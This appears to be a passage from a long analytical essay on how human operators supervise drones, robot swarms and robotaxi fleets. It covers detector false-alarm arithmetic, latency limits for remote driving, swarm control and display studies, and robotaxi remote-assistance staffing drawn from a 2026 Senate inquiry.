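### What false alarms do to a search

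A detector can reduce the number of pictures further by marking those that seem to show a person. Suppose the drones have taken 1,000 images, two of which each show a different missing person. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 95 per cent of the images that show someone, and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, so it also flags 2 per cent of the others:

- real alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
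- false alerts: 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20

The operator receives about 22 alerts, but only about two of them, or one in eleven or twelve, show a person. The detector classifies about 98 per cent of all images correctly, but most of its alerts are false because empty images are so common.

If the alerts arrive in random order, there is more than a one in four chance that the first ten are all false. By the eleventh, the operator may be dismissing pictures at a glance, and could miss a casualty that the detector correctly flagged. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites research in which unreliable agents lowered trust and raised stress, while reliable agents made people more likely to accept false alarms. Operators therefore still need to check the alerts from a better detector.

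People also miss a target more often simply because it seldom appears, as laboratory experiments on visual search have found. The office-hall experiments were a poor test of this effect because participants found a victim about every two minutes and worked for only 15 minutes at a time.

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alerts but causes it to miss more people. A stricter setting might, for example, have a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent.

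| Setting | Real alerts | False alerts | Chance of missing at least one of the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 20 | 10% |
| Stricter | 1.4 | 2 | 51% |

The operator now has three or four alerts to check instead of 22, and about two in five are real, but the chance of missing someone is five times as high. At ten seconds each, the 22 alerts from the original setting take less than four minutes to check, while all 1,000 images would take nearly three hours, so the original setting is the obvious choice for a recorded search. The case for it is weaker in a live search. If each of the twelve drones sends an image every five seconds, 1,000 images arrive in seven minutes, and checking the alerts takes about half of the operator's time.

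A second look can help more than a stricter threshold. If a drone returns to each flagged patch and the detector has the same error rates again, about 2.2 alerts remain, and 82 per cent of them are real. This assumes that the errors in the two looks are independent, but they often aren't, because a warm stump still looks warm from the other side. A colour picture or a closer pass gives more independent evidence than repeating the same thermal image.

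In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues added a fallible detector to the image queue to test how people work with one. Thirty people took part, again with twelve simulated robots. The detector worked unrealistically well on computer-generated scenes, so the researchers gave each image without a likely victim a 20 per cent chance of a false box. One group saw the boxes, while for the other the detector only affected the order of the images.

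People who saw the boxes made 52.9 per cent more wrong marks, missed no fewer victims and reported higher workload. False alarms explain only part of this. The queue kept showing victims the operator had already marked, and the boxes led some people to mark the same victim two or three times, which counted as an error. The experiment is good evidence that highlighting can make a display worse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms. In the forest search, the system should at least record which patches the operator has already judged.

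### Delay and the move from steering to tasking

Every picture of a distant scene is slightly old. If a drone flies at ten metres per second and its video arrives half a second late, the operator sees the ground that was below the drone five metres back. An operator who marks a warm patch will therefore mark the wrong spot if the software uses the drone's current position instead of the position recorded with the frame. Using the recorded position solves most of the problem for judging images. Delay is harder to handle in direct driving, because the driver needs to see the effect of each movement before making the next.

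*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeats thresholds for remote driving from an earlier review. A constant delay below 170 milliseconds has little effect, and drivers can adapt to delays of up to 300 milliseconds. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, driving becomes difficult even at low speed, and above 700 it is nearly impossible.

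Experiments broadly support the lower thresholds. In a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly affect driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did in demanding tasks such as steering between pylons. Drivers often coped with 300 milliseconds in simple or slow scenarios. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot with control delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that people were already working harder to keep up. The exact boundaries are uncertain because the sample was so small.

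Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own experiment does not fit the upper threshold so well. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car past obstacles, roadworks and pedestrians, with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay. The simulator already had a delay of about 413 milliseconds, so the total delay in the "300 millisecond" condition was about 700 milliseconds. People could still drive at this delay, and with the better video quality their average speed was equivalent to that in the best condition, within two kilometres per hour. This is poor evidence that they drove as safely. They corrected the steering more often, and the estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high as with 100 milliseconds of added delay. However, crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a 31 per cent reduction to a rate more than seven times as high.

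The experiment's physiological results also need caution. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues treat heart rate as an early warning of overload, but their results table shows both heart rate and the interval between heartbeats rising with delay, when the interval should shorten as heart rate rises.

Speed probably explains much of the disagreement between thresholds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, and a car at 20 kilometres per hour travels the same distance in 750 milliseconds. In the simulator, the average speed was a little above 20 kilometres per hour. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), which tested a real vehicle, found that steering could lag by up to 750 milliseconds and judged the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour. Much of that lag came from the vehicle's steering system, a delay that a faster network would not reduce.

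It is less clear how suddenly control breaks down as the delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which an automatic controller did the steering. Lane keeping was reliable with picture delays below 150 milliseconds and collapsed between 150 and 225. Human drivers may not face such a sharp limit, because they can slow down when the picture lags, as Chen and colleagues' participants did.

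Variation in delay also makes remote driving harder. A driver can learn to steer early to allow for a steady delay of a quarter of a second, but not for one that jumps between 100 and 400 milliseconds. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several studies in which remote drivers tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A network's average delay is therefore a poor measure of its suitability for remote driving. Kamtam and colleagues report mean 4G delays of 183 milliseconds for video and about 110 for vehicle control, which add up to nearly 300. For 5G they give a range from 60 to 260 milliseconds.

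Drivers cannot adapt to a delay of minutes, such as the one in controlling a Mars rover. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions. A rover moving at four centimetres per second would cover 48 metres during a 20-minute round trip, so an operator would see a rock in its path too late to steer around it. People on Earth instead choose a destination or a rock to photograph, and the rover avoids obstacles on the way. Wang and colleagues trace the use of still panoramas in the robot experiments to this way of working.

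Tasking can also make sense at shorter delays if the machine's neglect time is longer than the round trip plus the operator's decision time. If the link into a valley lags by two seconds, the operator should stop flying the drone by stick and tell it to circle the warm patch 20 metres up, although the pictures will still arrive two seconds late.

### When machines choose where to look

In the forest, the operator has so far chosen which patch to examine again, but software can make that kind of choice too. The US Space Force has a prototype called MACHINA that chooses what to observe with a worldwide network of telescopes tracking satellites and debris. A user enters an objective, such as keeping track of one satellite. The software breaks this into targets and constraints, turns them into observation requests for particular telescopes, and builds a schedule that maximizes an adjustable measure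 of value.

Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed seven or eight current and future users of the scheduling software MACHINA (the paper's text and table give different numbers). Users wanted to see the reasons behind a schedule and which objectives it served. One asked for a preview that would play the tentative schedule forward, because observations failed for reasons users could not see. Another wanted a human to approve each schedule before it ran. Interviewees also wanted to keep decisions about priorities ("I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself", one said), since people may know about political events or a commander's new intentions that are not in the software.

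These requests are sensible, but they are weak evidence about trust in actual use. Three of the interviewees were testing MACHINA for its developers, and four others spoke in a group, where people influence each other. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected opinions about an unfinished system and did not test whether a preview or an explanation helps users notice a bad schedule.

A bad schedule can be hard to notice because it determines what the operator sees. One interviewee pointed out that the existing system would make an error if two objects swapped places during a gap in observation. Suppose the software sends drones back to parts of the forest where the detector has already found warm patches. Those parts will produce more detections, while the rest of the forest will look empty partly because no drone has filmed it closely. The operator's map should therefore distinguish between ground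 that no drone has filmed, ground with footage that nobody has viewed, and ground that a person has checked.

Ranking images creates a similar blind spot. Brooks and colleagues' queue ranked each image by the estimated probability that it contained a victim, multiplied by the value of the new area it showed. The lowest probability was 0.1, so an image without a detection could still reach the operator, but often late. The detector looked for the colours of skin and clothing, so an image of a person covered in grey ash would probably have ended up far down the queue.

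Placing heated dummies under trees before a training flight would reveal much more about such a filter than sampling the images it rejects, because the organisers would know how many dummies the detector should have found. In the earlier example, the detector rejects about 978 images, which together contain an average of 0.1 missed people. An operator who checked 100 of them at random would find a missed person in about one search out of a hundred.

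### Captions and triage by vision-language models

Detectors mark part of an image and leave the operator to interpret it. Vision-language models, which produce text from images and text, can also describe the scene. A caption such as "adult lying beside a log, left leg bleeding" is quicker to read than a thermal image and needs far less bandwidth. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) proposes using these models to relieve operators who must interpret several drones' sensors while reporting through a rigid chain of command. This is an argument about how the models could help, and it would take a trial with operators to show how much work they save once people also check the captions.

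*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a working design that uses an existing vision-language model, adapted with images of roughly 50 victims whose injuries people had labelled. For each image, the model separately assesses injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, whether the eyes indicate alertness, and whether there is severe bleeding. It runs on local computers, so it can keep working without an internet connection. But 50 victims can include only a few examples of each kind of injury, and the model may do much worse with unfamiliar clothing, smoke or camera angles.

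Yaqoot, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *UAV-VLRR*, combined a vision-language model that interprets the scene with a controller that flies the drone around obstacles. In their own tests, the system was on average 33.75 per cent faster than a standard autopilot and 54.6 per cent faster than a human pilot. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not separate the benefit of better interpretation from that of faster flying. Speed also matters less if the system mistakes a warm stump for a person and sends the drone there.

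The false-alarm calculation also applies to captions. A model that describes people in 2 per cent of empty images will report about 20 false casualties per 1,000 empty images. A fluent description may be harder to doubt than a box around a few pixels. It can also include details the image does not support, such as that a person "is not moving" when the model was given only one frame. Operators should therefore receive the image with the caption, and for decisions such as which casualty a rescue team reaches first, they should judge the image before reading the caption.

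## Steering a swarm as a group

An operator can direct 120 drones with a single command as easily as 12, but the command works only through the rules each drone follows in responding to its neighbours, so its effect takes time to spread through the swarm.

### Group motion from three local rules

Craig Reynolds wrote one of the first flocking algorithms to animate birds for computer graphics. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey of the field, summarise its three rules:

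- Separation: avoid colliding with neighbours.
- Alignment: match the neighbours' speed and direction.
- Cohesion: move towards the middle of the neighbours.

If each drone in the forest applies these rules several times a second to every drone within 50 metres, the twelve drones will move as a flock, although none of them stores the flock's heading, centre or outline. The heading is a property of all twelve together, so the operator cannot change it in any one place.

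In a simple example, three drones fly north in a line, and each hears only the drones next to it. In every round, each drone takes the average of its own heading and the headings it hears. The operator turns the first drone 90 degrees to the east once, then lets it resume averaging. After one round the headings are 45, 30 and 0 degrees east of north. The group eventually settles at about 26 degrees, because averaging also turns the first drone back toward the heading of the other two. In a line of twelve, the same command turns the group by only about 5 degrees.

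The operator cannot correct these interactions one by one either, because a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a human's (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*).

The group's behaviour is also not obvious in advance from the rules. In a model by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, each animal moves away from neighbours in a small inner zone, aligns with those in a middle zone and moves towards those in an outer zone. The same rules produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel flock, depending on the zone sizes and starting positions.

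A central computer that planned every drone's path would hold the group's state in one place. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, recommend this for missions where failure could cost lives, because operators struggle to understand and influence a decentralised swarm in real time. Their table, based on qualitative judgements of the literature, rates central control with backup command nodes below decentralised control for fault tolerance and robust communication, although they conclude that it is better on every measure. Those two measures may matter most in a forest where drones keep losing the link in valleys.

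### Four ways to influence a swarm

Kolling and colleagues distinguish four control methods by what the operator changes: the behaviour, its parameters, the environment or a few selected robots.

The simplest method is to choose a behaviour from a list, such as "spread out" or "gather". Every drone that receives the command switches to the matching algorithm. The operator can broadcast the command or send it to one drone that passes it on, and neither puts much load on the radio network. The method fails if the operator picks the wrong behaviour, or if a drone behind a ridge misses the command and keeps spreading out while the others gather. In one experiment in the survey, people chose between spreading out and gathering to cover an area with obstacles, and their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent over 50 trials.

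An operator can also change a number in the rules, such as the preferred distance between drones. Each drone adopts the new number, but the group's response develops only as the drones react to each other. Raising the spacing in the forest from 20 to 60 metres would lengthen the search line until the gaps exceeded the 50-metre range of the rules and the drones lost track of their neighbours. Designers usually set such parameters before a mission, and Kolling and colleagues found little research on operators changing them during one. In one proposal, each simulated aircraft has a "conformity" parameter that determines whether it follows the operator's hint that a region contains targets.

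The third method is to mark the environment with virtual beacons or virtual pheromones, which work like the scent trails of ants. Robots react when they sense a mark, so its influence spreads as they move through the area. A beacon over the ravine could make every drone that comes within 100 metres slow down and circle, including drones that arrive later and drones whose position the operator does not know. But if the operator forgets to remove the beacon, it will keep drones circling there long after they have searched the ravine. The survey cites a simulation in which operators used virtual pheromones with up to 50,000 robots. This suggests that the number of robots does not prevent operators from sending this kind of command, but it is little evidence of how well people can predict the effects.

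Finally, the operator can steer one or a few leaders and rely on the others to follow. In the line of three drones, all three will eventually turn east if the first one holds its new course instead of averaging. However, the last drone needs fourteen rounds to come within ten degrees of that course, and a leader that flies too far ahead before then can lose the group. In the experiments Kolling and colleagues describe, operators had better control if followers could recognise the leader and copy its heading directly than if an unrecognised leader shifted the average, except when the robots' sensors made large errors. Steering a leader continuously also requires a link with little delay.

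Some evidence supports leader control. In a small user study reported in the survey, swarms with a human-steered robot found radiation sources significantly better than fully autonomous swarms did. An operator can also steer a "predator" that repels its neighbours. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) cites work in which leaders moved a compact flock more effectively, while predators could split it.

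### Selection and beacons in a foraging task

The same 2013 paper reports an experiment comparing two of these methods. Thirty-two people, most of them students, each directed simulated robots in five-minute missions. Simulated people appeared at random places, and nearby robots collected information from them. The information lost value while no robot was close enough to collect it. The robots also had to maintain a chain of radio links back to a base station.

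Some participants used selection control, drawing a rectangle around a group of robots and choosing a behaviour for it. The others placed beacons that imposed a behaviour on every robot within range. All participants could choose from the same seven behaviours. The table gives averages per mission with 100 robots.

| | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions from the operator | 56 | 39 |
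| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by individual robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacons changed the robots' behaviour more often but produced lower scores. Among beacon users, those whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower, which suggests that many of the changes interrupted useful work.

Kolling and colleagues also varied the number of robots from 50 to 200, making each robot weaker in the larger swarms so that total capability stayed about the same. In their fitted trends, scores fell by about 122 points with selection and 220 with beacons from the smallest swarm to the largest. Selection's advantage did not hold at 50 robots, where beacon users collected 39 per cent of the available information and selection users 37 per cent.

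The results also cast doubt on the idea that a swarm takes the same effort to control at any size. With selection and 50 robots, people who gave more instructions scored hardly any better than others. With 200 robots, the correlation between instructions and score was 0.79. This suggests that extra work helped more with large swarms, though it does not prove that the extra instructions caused the higher scores. One reason may be that operators rarely command the whole swarm at once. If they divide it into k groups, their effort grows at least in proportion to k, and faster if the groups interfere with each other.

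On the open map, robots left to wander randomly collected 64 per cent of the available information, while operators collected 49 per cent using selection and 38 per cent using beacons. On a map with rooms and narrow corridors, the random swarm collected only 29 per cent, and the two groups of operators collected 35 and 30 per cent. The best automatic methods, which pushed robots apart and drew them towards the simulated people, beat both groups on all five maps.

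The researchers deliberately made that comparison favour the software. They had written the automatic methods for this task but gave the operators only general behaviours, because designers of real missions cannot foresee every task. The operators also had just 25 minutes of training. An experienced operator who had helped to program the system collected 72 per cent on the open map using selection control.

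The ranking reversed in a different task. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019), ten people used a tablet to make a few small robots move an object. When they could steer only the robots, they needed a median of 52 interactions. When they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination, the median was one, because the software then calculated how the robots should push it. Much of the difference comes from that software, which people could not use when steering only the robots. An environmental command works well when the robots can do the rest of the job themselves, which the foraging robots could not.

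### Steering by a coverage map

A search operator often wants a swarm to give some areas a lot of attention, others some, and everywhere else a little, which a behaviour or a beacon can't express. Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, let the operator shade regions on a touchscreen, and their software turns the shading into a map of how much attention each place should get. They call a search ergodic if the robots spend time in each place in proportion to the attention the map assigns it.

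Suppose the operator gives the ridge a weight of 50 per cent, the ravine 30 per cent and the rest of the forest 20 per cent. Twelve drones searching for an hour have 720 drone-minutes to spend, so they should spend 360 over the ridge, 216 over the ravine and 144 elsewhere. The planner measures how far the search departs from the map:

E = q · Σₖ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

The formula breaks both the desired map and the pattern of where the drones spend their time into waves, from broad ones that cross the whole forest to fine ripples. For each wave k, φₖ is its strength in the desired map and cₖ is its strength in the drones' pattern. The number q only sets how much the total counts. E is zero when the two match, and each drone chooses movements that reduce E.

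The weight Λₖ is larger for broad waves. On a two-dimensional map it equals (1 + |k|²)^(−3/2), so a wave with |k| = 1 counts about 360 times as much as one ten times as fine. This strongly pushes the drones to get the balance between ridge and ravine right before they fill small gaps.

Each drone plans its own route, but the drones share their values of cₖ and use the group's average, so time one drone spends over the ravine reduces the need for others to go there. A drone that loses contact carries on as if it had to cover the whole map alone. The search continues, but less efficiently, because that drone repeats work.

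The method can still mislead an operator. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so shading the streams takes time away from the ridge. The formula also measures time rather than visibility, so ten minutes over thick smoke count as much as ten over open ground. Prabhakar and colleagues tested the system in simulation and in a field trial with four ground rovers. The simulated robots could cover the shaded regions while avoiding a hazard and gathering at an object they had found. The field trial is convincing evidence that the planner runs on real machines, but four rovers are too few to show much about large swarms.

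### When waiting improves the result

A swarm can do better when neglected, whereas fan-out calculations assume that a neglected robot does worse. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where the operator may need to let the swarm settle before giving another command.

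A flock can break apart if the operator sends a second command too soon after the first. Suppose neighbouring drones fly 30 metres apart and lose each other beyond 50 metres. Each turn reaches some drones later than others, which widens the largest gap by 15 metres. The cohesion rule then removes this extra distance at one metre per second. After one turn the gap is 45 metres. If a second turn follows five seconds later, the gap grows from 40 to 55 metres and the flock splits. If the operator waits 15 seconds, the gap returns to 30 metres before the second turn and never exceeds 45.

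Waiting to send a new command can also save time when nothing breaks. For example, two drones might start side by side and spread out toward points 80 metres to the left and right, each covering half of its remaining distance every ten seconds. If the operator then wants them to stop at 40 metres instead, the time they take to settle there depends on when the new command reaches them.

| Command arrives after | Distance from the new place at that moment | Both drones in place, to within a metre, after |
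|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40 metres | 53 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 17 metres | 46 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 metres | 10 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 20 metres | 63 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 30 metres | 79 seconds |

When a command arrives after ten seconds, both drones are exactly where the operator wants them. An immediate command makes them slow down early, because their speed depends on the distance to their target. Waiting would not help in this case if the drones always flew at the same speed, so the benefit depends on the swarm's control rule. The halving rule is a very simple linear system. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm to calculate the best time to issue a command.

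Communication delay makes it harder to command the drones at the right moment. Suppose pictures and commands each take five seconds to travel. After 15 seconds, the operator sees the drones reach 40 metres, and a command sent then arrives at second 20. By that time the drones are 60 metres out, and they don't finish until second 63, later than if the operator had commanded them at the start. For the command to arrive at the right moment, the operator has to send it after five seconds, when the screen still shows the drones side by side.

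When commands reach a swarm after a delay, a predictive display can help by showing where the robots will be when a command arrives. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, delay made it harder to find targets with a swarm, and a predictive display helped to remove this effect. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reports that the display predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead, and that operators who used it with the delay performed as well as those who had no delay. The prediction has to include the swarm's rules, because extending each robot's current course in a straight line would miss the effect of its neighbours.

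The evidence for waiting while a swarm adjusts is mixed. Kolling and colleagues' survey reports that operators who gave frequent commands in Walker and colleagues' experiment did worse than those who let the swarm adjust. But two ways of timing commands worked equally well in that experiment. In the foraging task, frequent instructions were associated with higher scores under selection control. A likely explanation is that robots must reach agreement to align or form a shape, but mostly don't need to when a selected group is sent to a point.

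People can learn some of this timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants in a shape-changing task learned to give their input close to the best moment, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their performance.

### Displays that hide faulty robots

The display determines whether an operator can tell that a swarm has settled. It can show every robot, an outline around the group, or a density map that colours the ground by the number of robots in each area. Showing every robot preserves the most information, but 120 moving symbols are hard to follow, and transmitting every robot's position uses bandwidth.

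Operators often don't need to see every robot. In one foraging experiment in Kolling and colleagues' survey, people who saw only the swarm's estimated centre and average direction performed about as well as those who saw every robot's position. Such abstract displays suit some tasks better than others. Roundtree and colleagues review studies in which they were worse for guiding a swarm to a place while avoiding others, but as good or better for recognising the group's structure or coping with variable bandwidth. In their own experiment, operators supervised four groups of 200 simulated aircraft, and each group had to choose the best of several sites. The abstract display improved performance and reduced the differences between operators. The task was about each group's collective choice, which an abstract display can show directly.

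A broken robot is easy to miss on such a display. If one of twelve drones gets stuck in a tree 300 metres behind the rest, the group's average position shifts by 25 metres. With 120 drones, it shifts by only 2.5 metres. An outline would stretch towards the stuck drone and might reveal it, but not a drone that keeps its place with a dead camera. A density map would colour that drone's strip as well covered, because the map is based on the number of robots, whether or not their cameras work.

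Swarm-level commands, like swarm-level displays, cannot single out a robot that needs help. In another test by Patel and colleagues, five robots had to move two objects, and four of them started with the first. The second object did not move until a person reassigned some of the robots. A practical compromise is to show a summary of the group, mark robots that behave abnormally, and let the operator select them.

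In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) tested a tablet interface for guiding a swarm. Thirty-one people used it to guide 20 simulated robots to a target through hazards that were scattered, moving or spreading. The robots searched by themselves, each using the best positions found in its neighbourhood. To make robots avoid a square on the map, participants tapped it. The screen showed trapped robots in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. A swipe pushed every robot near the finger and could free a trapped one. The designers did not let participants select a single robot, because robots that are close together are hard to tap.

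At least one robot came closer to the target in 98 per cent of the tasks, and more than half of the robots reached it in nearly 67 per cent. Participants kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94 per cent. These results show that people could use the interface, but not how much the interface helped, because the robots were already searching for the target by themselves. The system also sent participants the grid coordinates of hazards, which they marked by hand. Software could have done much of this, so the study is a limited test of human judgement.

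### When the swarm changes size

The number of drones an operator supervises may change during a search as batteries run out and drones return. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of how such changes affect the operator, with 16 and 18 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips in which red, blue, green and yellow drones crossed a map and one disappeared. For each clip, they named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by two at a time. In the second, it ranged from 8 to 24 and changed by 4 to 16.

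For a swarm of a given size, people tended to report the same or higher workload if the previous clip had shown a slightly larger swarm than if it had shown one of the same size. If the previous swarm had been slightly smaller, they tended to report the same or lower workload. Hunt and colleagues interpret this to mean that workload lingers after a decrease and that people adjust gradually to an increase. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. With changes of eight drones, the difference in workload disappeared, but people were less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

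A simpler explanation for the workload ratings is that participants may have kept each rating close to their previous one. Someone who had just rated a clip with fourteen drones a 5 might rate the next clip, with twelve, close to 5, while someone who had just rated ten drones a 3 might rate twelve close to 3. This would produce both effects without any lingering strain, although some participants did describe a change in the number of drones as unsettling.

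Hunt and colleagues also conclude that large changes "shock" operators into a mental reset, and suggest that designers could use such changes to clear lingering workload. The evidence is weak. They originally hypothesized that workload would deviate more from the baseline after larger changes, but the measured deviations were smaller. Participants did report surprise and stress after large increases, but that does not justify causing such increases deliberately.

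The colour-spotting task limits what we can learn from the study about swarm control. Participants never commanded the drones, waited for a formation to settle or decided what to do about a loss. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone, and that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The clips also lasted only seven seconds, too short to measure whether any extra workload lasts for several minutes after two drones leave a search.

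## Overseeing a fleet that asks for help

A command to a swarm goes to the whole group, but the machines in a fleet have separate tasks, and an operator may step in only when one needs help. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, work this way. The public learned much more about their remote staff in early 2026, after a power cut in San Francisco left many of the cars stuck in traffic and a US senator questioned seven companies.

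### From the vehicle's question to its next move

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a vehicle's question or suggests an action, but the vehicle still drives itself. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they provide it. Aurora runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox work mainly on passenger vehicles. The collection of their replies opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

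In an example from Motional, a car reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends the company's centre in Las Vegas a request with information about the situation and a proposed plan. An agent looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its software finds it safe. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays in a minimal risk condition, the safest state a machine can reach by itself when it cannot continue, and Motional may send someone to fetch it.

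Waymo's cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently continue without an answer. Software assigns the request to an available agent with the right certification. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to providing a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime. The car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The number of requests is therefore higher than the number of times a person changes what a car does, although each request may still take some of an agent's time.

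All seven companies said their vehicles can reject advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check protects against outdated pictures and careless suggestions, but only if the software can recognise the danger. A car often asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, so it may also misjudge the answer. For example, its sensors can confirm that a path is clear even though the car has missed a rule that makes the path illegal. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

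If an Aurora truck asks for help and receives no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox's robotaxis can also pull over without help. But a car that waits in a traffic lane blocks the cars behind it, even if it is in no danger itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for this reason. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle can reach such a condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle depends on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that stops in an active lane where a human driver would not.

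### Remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported allowing this in service, as a last resort. An agent can take over at 2 miles per hour or less and drive at up to 10, for example to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. That limit is about 16 kilometres per hour, below the 20 kilometres per hour that *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* judged safe in its road test.

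A remote driver has to prevent collisions, for example by noticing a child stepping into the road and braking in time, while a remote assistant can leave this to the vehicle. Remote assistance therefore tolerates more delay, and an assistant can move on to another vehicle after each answer instead of staying with one car until it is safe, as a remote driver must.

It is hard to say whether some commands count as remote driving. Tesla's agents can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards. A Waymo tool lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and said that nobody had used the tool outside training. However, the agent decides when the car moves and in which direction, so the tool is at least a limited form of remote control.

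### Staffing and response times

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Agents answer requests from a common pool rather than each watching 43 cars, and some of the 70 belong to a specialised team that deals with collisions, the police and towing. Many of the vehicles are parked or charging. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at once, or 23 per agent.

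The workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. The fleet provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent could give 120 an hour, so the published staffing could support up to three and a half answers per ride. We therefore can't tell from the staffing ratio alone whether the cars are nearly independent or need frequent help.

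Later figures do not fill this gap. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the service was in 15 US cities by August. In September, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* reported a fleet of over 3,800 vehicles but repeated the February figure of 70 remote agents. Those numbers would give about 54 vehicles per agent, but they come from different dates. The same article says each Waymo depot has about 70 staff, roughly the number of remote agents on duty worldwide.

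*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on the letters and on follow-up questions to the companies. Its main finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but that share would also fall if the number of such interactions stayed the same while others increased.

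The companies are right that a high request rate does not make a car unsafe, since a cautious car may ask for confirmation it does not need. For the same reason, Markey's office oversimplifies when it treats frequent help as evidence against the companies' claims of autonomy. Cities still need to know the rate, and how far it rises in an emergency, to judge whether a company has enough agents. Regulators could ask for the number of requests per thousand miles, the share that an agent answers, and the time each answer takes.

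The Senate report also compares delays. The figures below are for one direction, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | None published |
| Nuro | 200 | None published |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | None published | None published |

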